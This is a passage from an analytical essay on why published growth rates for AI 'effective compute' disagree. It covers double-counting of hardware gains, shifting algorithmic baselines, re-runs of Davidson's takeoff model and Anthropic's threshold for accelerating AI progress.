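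Version 3.4 handles cause better than version 2.1, because a spending boom alone no longer meets the threshold. But Anthropic now has to judge how fast AI would have improved without automation and how much of the difference automation explains, neither of which version 2.1 required. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Measuring a doubling

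Testing for acceleration doesn't require an estimate of effective compute. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the rate of progress means doubling the slope of capability over time. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so a doubling would be 1.1 units a year. Converting these rates into effective compute gives about 26x and 700x a year, but it adds uncertainty about how much capability rises with compute, which comparing the slopes directly avoids.

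Equal steps on the scale still have to represent equal progress. If a new set of benchmarks spreads the best models further apart, progress will seem to accelerate even though only the measurement has changed. And if the best models get nearly every question right, a real acceleration might not show up.

One-off improvements could also set off a false alarm. In Anthropic's example, a single new technique worth 10x, about as much as early reasoning training, would raise that year's total from 9x to 90x. The year would pass the speed test even if people developed the technique without help from AI. This is a good reason to ask what caused the increase and whether the trend is likely to continue, although both answers will depend on judgement.

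The past record in version 3.4 covers only periods without significant AI contributions to research, so Anthropic also has to choose a cutoff date for when those contributions became significant. If the date is too late, the record will include progress that AI had already sped up, and the threshold will rise. For example, if the record were 16x a year instead of 9x, progress would have to reach 256x instead of 81x.

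Outside reviewers may be able to examine such choices. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires at least one to review a Risk Report if it covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer would see almost everything and could publish disagreements with the company's reasoning. But the company can keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential, so the public would still lack the figures needed to calculate its effective compute.

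## Why published growth rates for effective compute disagree

Published growth rates for effective compute range from about 2.3x to 35x a year. The table shows what each of the six cases counts. Cotra gives her inputs separately, so her figure is the product of those inputs.

| Case | FLOP/$ | Spending | Run length | Pretraining algorithms | Post-training | Baseline | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
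| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2012 methods | 17x |
| Cotra, from 2025 | Yes | Yes | No separate term | Yes, as a lower requirement | No separate term | 2020 algorithms | 2.3x to 2.6x |
| Davidson, before AI speeds up research | Yes | Yes | No separate term | Yes | No separate term | 2020 algorithms | 5x, falling to 2.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2014–2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2014 methods | 10.8x (algorithms alone: 2.7x) |
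| Aschenbrenner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Counted separately | GPT-2, then GPT-4 | 10x |
| Anthropic, 2018–2024 average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the danger threshold, not in the testing trigger | Start of each year (threshold), last tested model (trigger) | 35x (without post-training: 11.8x) |

With post-training excluded, the four cases based on past trends roughly agree, at between 10x and 17x a year. Cotra and Davidson get much less because they were forecasting years in which they expected spending to run into limits. Both also assumed slower algorithmic progress than researchers had measured.

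Some of the agreement among the other four estimates is coincidental. Hernandez and Brown combined faster growth in physical compute (about 10x a year) with slower algorithmic progress (1.7x) than Anthropic did (4.2x and 2.8x, respectively).

The 10x trend ends with AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* leaves out the AlphaGo systems because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them raises the estimated growth rate before their release and lowers the rate afterwards from about 4x a year to 3.3x. For the years since 2020, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives 4.8x a year. If algorithms improve 3x a year, rates of 3.3x, 4x and 4.8x imply that effective compute grows 9.9x, 12x and 14.4x a year. People who agree about algorithms can therefore get totals that differ by almost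 half, depending on which training runs and years they include.

### One invented year

Suppose a developer trains a record-sized model every year. This year it spends twice as much on chips as last year, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing speed. The training run lasts 100 days instead of 80, which is 1.25 times as long. Physical compute therefore grows by

2 × 1.4 × 1.25 = 3.5

Better pretraining algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, and better post-training is worth another factor of 2. The developer's progress that year could be any of these:

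| What the author counts | Calculation | Growth | Time to reach 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining algorithms alone | 3 | 3x | 6.3 years |
| Algorithms and cheaper hardware, with a fixed budget and run length | 3 × 1.4 | 4.2x | 4.8 years |
| Algorithms and all physical compute (the usual sense) | 3 × 3.5 | 10.5x | 2.9 years |
| The same, plus post-training | 3 × 3.5 × 2 | 21x | 2.3 years |

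The 3x figure is the reduction in compute needed to match last year's model before post-training. The 4.2x figure is what a university lab would gain if its budget and schedule stayed the same. The 10.5x figure applies to forecasts of the largest training runs. The 21x figure describes models after post-training, but only on tasks where post-training gives a further factor of 2.

The 4.2x shouldn't be used to predict what would happen if every lab's budget stopped growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how the length of the tasks AI can complete depends on compute, including the compute used for experiments. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length, which can only happen if algorithmic progress slows too. A single lab on a fixed budget can still use methods that richer labs discover, but if no lab's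 budget grew, there would be fewer of them.

(The same paper puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year, close to the usual 3x. It gets there by comparing how task length rises with training compute in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.)

Run length is a separate factor here only because "spending" means the purchase price of the chips. If a developer rented its chips by the hour, its bill would rise 2.5x, because it would rent twice as many dollars' worth of chips for 25 percent longer. Its physical compute would still grow 3.5x (2.5 × 1.4). The bill already includes run length, so multiplying by it again would wrongly give 4.4x for physical compute and 13.1x for effective compute.

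Forecasts of hardware prices differ in the same way. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with answers from a forecasting tournament on existential risk. The tournament asked for the lowest price of one billion FLOP per second of processor speed, while Cotra's input is FLOP per dollar. To convert one into the other, you have to assume how long the processor will run before it is replaced.

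How long the run lasts matters for the future as well. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4x longer each year, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. Without that factor, growth of 4.8x a year would fall to 3.4x unless developers added chips faster. With algorithms at 3x, effective compute would then grow about 10x a year instead of 14x. (Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute to longer runs. Measured in OOMs, 1.4x is only about a fifth of 4.8x, so the two statements don't quite fit together.)

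### Counting hardware twice

A forecaster could also get 14.7x for the invented year, by multiplying 3.5x for physical compute, 3x for algorithms and 1.4x for better chips:

3.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 14.7

This is wrong because the developer performed those FLOP on the better chips, so the 3.5x already includes the hardware improvement. The mistake is easy to make when growth in training compute and growth in FLOP per dollar appear on separate charts, because they look like separate reasons for progress.

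You can avoid counting hardware gains twice by checking whether a trend is measured in FLOP or dollars. A FLOP trend already includes the effect of cheaper hardware, but a dollar trend needs to be multiplied by the growth in FLOP per dollar.

An extra 1.4x per year makes little difference in a single year, but it compounds to 5.4x over five years and 29x over ten. In the invented example, it would shorten the time needed to cross a gap of 4 orders of magnitude from 3.9 years to 3.4.

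Some improvements are hard to assign to either hardware or algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that the original transformer could in principle handle text of any length, but that beyond a fairly short length its memory demands would have left the chips almost idle. A method that fixes this may let a dollar buy many more FLOP without changing the number required. Researchers who count FLOP would credit the improvement to price-performance, while those who look at what was invented would call it an algorithm. Either classification is fine as long as the improvement is counted only once.

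### 12x against 2.5x, or 10.7x against 3.6x?

In 2025 a forecaster re-ran Davidson's takeoff model with newer data from Epoch AI and wrote that effective compute was growing about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x in the original interactive model. Scott Alexander used this forecaster's work on Astral Codex Ten, but he put actual growth at 10.7x a year and the growth Cotra and Davidson expected at 3.6x. In Davidson's own report for Open Philanthropy, growth starts at about 5x a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) and falls to about 2.5x (0.4 orders of magnitude).

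The two higher figures both use 3x a year for algorithmic progress and differ only in the growth rate they use for physical compute. The 12x figure uses 4x, the bottom of the re-run's range of 4x to 5x. Alexander's 10.7x uses 3.6x, which he calculates from spending, the price of compute and the length of training runs.

The forecaster also noted that spending growth of 2.6x and a hardware gain of 35 percent a year multiply to only 3.5x, below Epoch AI's headline figure of 4.6x for physical compute. He said the 35 percent was sensitive to which years you measure, and treated anything from 35 to 60 percent as reasonable. That range alone covers most of the difference between 10.7x and 12x.

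The lower figures are harder to explain. The forecaster listed most of the settings behind his 2.5x, so we can compare them with Davidson's estimates for the period after investors "wake up" to AI. The hardware figure in the last column is 2.5x divided by the other three.

| Factor | Davidson's estimate (OOMs a year) | Settings behind the 2.5x (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute | 0.10 | 0.09 |
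| Share of the world's AI chips in the largest run | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| FLOP/$ | 0.10 | about 0.03 |
| Software | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Davidson also reaches about 0.4 OOMs (2.5x) a year, but the match with the re-run is a coincidence. Davidson's growth slows to that rate only later, when the largest run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips and most of the growth comes from software and hardware. In the re-run's list, the largest factor is the largest run's growing share of chips, and hardware hardly contributes.

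Hardware progress probably explains the difference between 2.5x and 3.6x. Alexander puts expected algorithmic progress at 30 percent a year, or 1.3x, so a total of 3.6x requires physical compute to grow about 2.8x. The settings in the table imply that spending on the largest run grows 1.9x a year, so FLOP per dollar would have to grow nearly 1.5x. That is within the 35 to 60 percent range for recent hardware, whereas a total of 2.5x leaves room for a hardware gain of only about 7 percent.

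Alexander's 3.6x can't describe Cotra's forecast for the years after 2025, since her inputs for that period multiply to no more than 2.6x. His article also uses 3.6x for both the expected growth of effective compute and the actual growth of physical compute, so someone skimming it could conclude that the forecasters correctly predicted the growth of effective compute.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, had already put growth in effective compute over the previous decade at about 1 OOM (10x) a year, close to both "new" figures. He also mentions in passing in the report that software was doubling roughly once a year. But he followed Cotra in using a slower doubling time of 2.5 years for the algorithms that matter for AGI. He called this conservative and warned that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by 2 to 5 years.

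The 12x figure is a measured trend, while the 2.5x figure comes from a forecast that the trend would slow down. That forecast was too low for the years up to 2025, so correcting it in the re-run was right. The correction was needed because growth didn't slow when Davidson's settings implied it would, not because researchers had since discovered a much faster trend.

### How far the new inputs moved the date

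The re-run made two changes. It raised the growth rates, and it lowered the amount of effective compute needed to automate the whole economy. The forecaster reported what each change did on its own:

| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original interactive model | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

(The 2043 that people often quote for Davidson is the median from his report.)

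Alexander presents the forecaster's overall answer, 2030, as the result of using Epoch AI's numbers. The growth rates alone would give a later date. The remaining difference comes from cutting the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

That cut depends on a guess about what AI could already do. The forecaster estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used around 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. He then used Davidson's gap of 6 OOMs between 1 and 100 percent automation to work out how much more compute full automation would need. He considered any starting point from 1 to 10 percent reasonable and admitted that the choice was hard to ground in evidence. The growth rates are also uncertain, but they come from records of real training runs.

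Separately, the two changes bring the date forward by about five and eight years, but together they bring it forward by only eleven or twelve, because a lower requirement saves less time when effective compute grows faster. A 5,000x reduction (3.7 OOMs) equals more than nine years of growth at 2.5x a year, but less than three and a half years at 12x.

The forecaster didn't assume 12x a year would last, either. In his central scenario, growth in physical compute slows from 4x to 2.5x a year by about 2030, mainly because of cost, and algorithmic progress slows from 3x to about 2.25x. Effective compute would then grow 5.6x a year, not much faster than Davidson's initial 5x. In the forecaster's scenarios, full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 on central assumptions, 2026 on aggressive ones and 2035 on conservative ones.

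Alexander also writes that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. This is true only if you also remove her limits on how far algorithms can improve. For example, a training run might require 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Under her assumptions about prices and spending, and her 2-year halving time for the compute required, a project can afford that run in about 2041. If algorithms instead improve 3x a year without limit, the date moves to about 2032. But her medium-horizon hypothesis limits the total improvement to 1,000-fold, which algorithms would reach by 2026 at 3x a year. After that, the project has to wait for cheaper chips and bigger budgets, so the date is again 2041.

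### Other ways to misread a growth rate

Ho and colleagues (2024) use "effective compute" both for algorithms alone and for algorithms combined with physical compute. A reader who mistook the combined figure, 10.8x a year, for the gain from algorithms alone and multiplied it by 4x for physical compute would get 43x a year. That isn't far above Anthropic's 35x, so the mistake might not be obvious.

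Catch-up rates can cause a similar error. At three of the capability thresholds in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, where the unusually compute-heavy models don't affect the result, the required compute falls by 16x to 26x a year. Multiplying these rates by the 3.5x from the hypothetical year would give 56x to 91x, which is far too high for a frontier developer, who has no better model to copy.

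#### Requirements that fall and requirements that don't

Authors use "effective" to describe the compute a model needs as well as the compute a developer has. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, for example, refers to "effective FLOP requirements", which it measures against 2023 algorithms. These requirements stay fixed as algorithms improve, while the physical compute needed to meet them falls.

If a model needs 10^30 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and algorithms improve 3x a year, the physical requirement in 2026 is about 4 × 10^28 FLOP. The effective requirement is still 10^30 FLOP. A reader who thinks "effective" means "after allowing for better algorithms" might compare the lower number with the effective compute available in 2026, which would count three years of progress twice.

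A similar mistake is possible when updating the forecast. Epoch AI adjusted its distribution because training runs of around 10^25 FLOP hadn't produced transformative AI. This needed no conversion in 2023, when physical and effective compute were equal. If a run of 10^26 physical FLOP in 2025 also failed to produce transformative AI, you would have to convert it to 9 × 10^26 effective FLOP before making the same adjustment.

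#### Baselines that change without the number changing

Davidson's report gives 10^36 FLOP as the requirement for AGI with 2020 algorithms, but the interactive model labels the same figure "FLOP with 2022 algorithms". Two years of algorithmic progress should have lowered the requirement, by only 1.7x at Davidson's own rate for software, but by 9x, or nearly an order of magnitude, at 3x a year. Even a 9x gap is small next to his uncertainty about the requirement, though growth of 2.5x a year would take more than two years to cover it.

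The re-run also gives two figures in "effective FLOP" for Llama 3.1 405B. The first, 3 × 10^25, is the physical count, calculated by multiplying parameters, training tokens and six. The second, 5 × 10^26, includes the improvement in algorithms since 2022. The forecaster later uses the second figure, but anyone who copied the first would understate the model's effective compute by a factor of 17.

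#### A company's budget and its largest run

Epoch AI reports that spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI, with Anthropic's totaling almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. These rates measure dollars rather than physical compute, and they cover the whole company, including experiments and running models for customers.

The largest training run may be a small part of a company's compute spending. The forecaster who re-ran Davidson's model mentioned an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train. OpenAI's total compute costs in 2024 were about $7 billion, so the run was perhaps 6 percent of a year's budget. The largest run could therefore grow tenfold without the budget growing much. The budget could also quadruple while the largest run stayed the same size, if the extra money went on serving more customers. Davidson avoids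 this problem by giving the largest run's share of the world's chips its own growth rate.

#### From more compute to "better" AI

Alexander explains the 10.7x by saying that each year you can train an AI "10.7x better than the last year". But effective compute measures what went into the model, and performance usually rises much more slowly. If prediction error falls as compute to the power −0.05, as in the earlier example, 10.7x more effective compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. You can't tell from the growth rate whether that cut makes the model 10.7 times more useful.

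A growth rate for the frontier also may not apply to any particular pair of models. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that GPT-5 probably used less than 1 OOM more training compute than GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about 2 OOMs more. It cites an AI-written summary of Epoch AI's estimates, which puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-5 at about 5 × 10^25, an increase of only 2.5x in 29 months. It also argues that much of the improvement came from letting models compute for longer before they answer, which training compute doesn't include.

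If algorithms improve 3x a year, GPT-5's effective compute would be about 36 times GPT-4's. If effective compute instead grew at the invented year's rate of 10.5x, the increase over the 29 months between the two models would be nearly 300x. One of the AI Futures Project's modellers has said that their model treats the increase as 10,000x. That figure may include growth in compute that went into other training runs, and gains from post-training that the 3x leaves out. Whatever the reason, the physical compute of these two models explains very little of the 10,000x, and nearly all of it depends on what the modellers chose to count as software.
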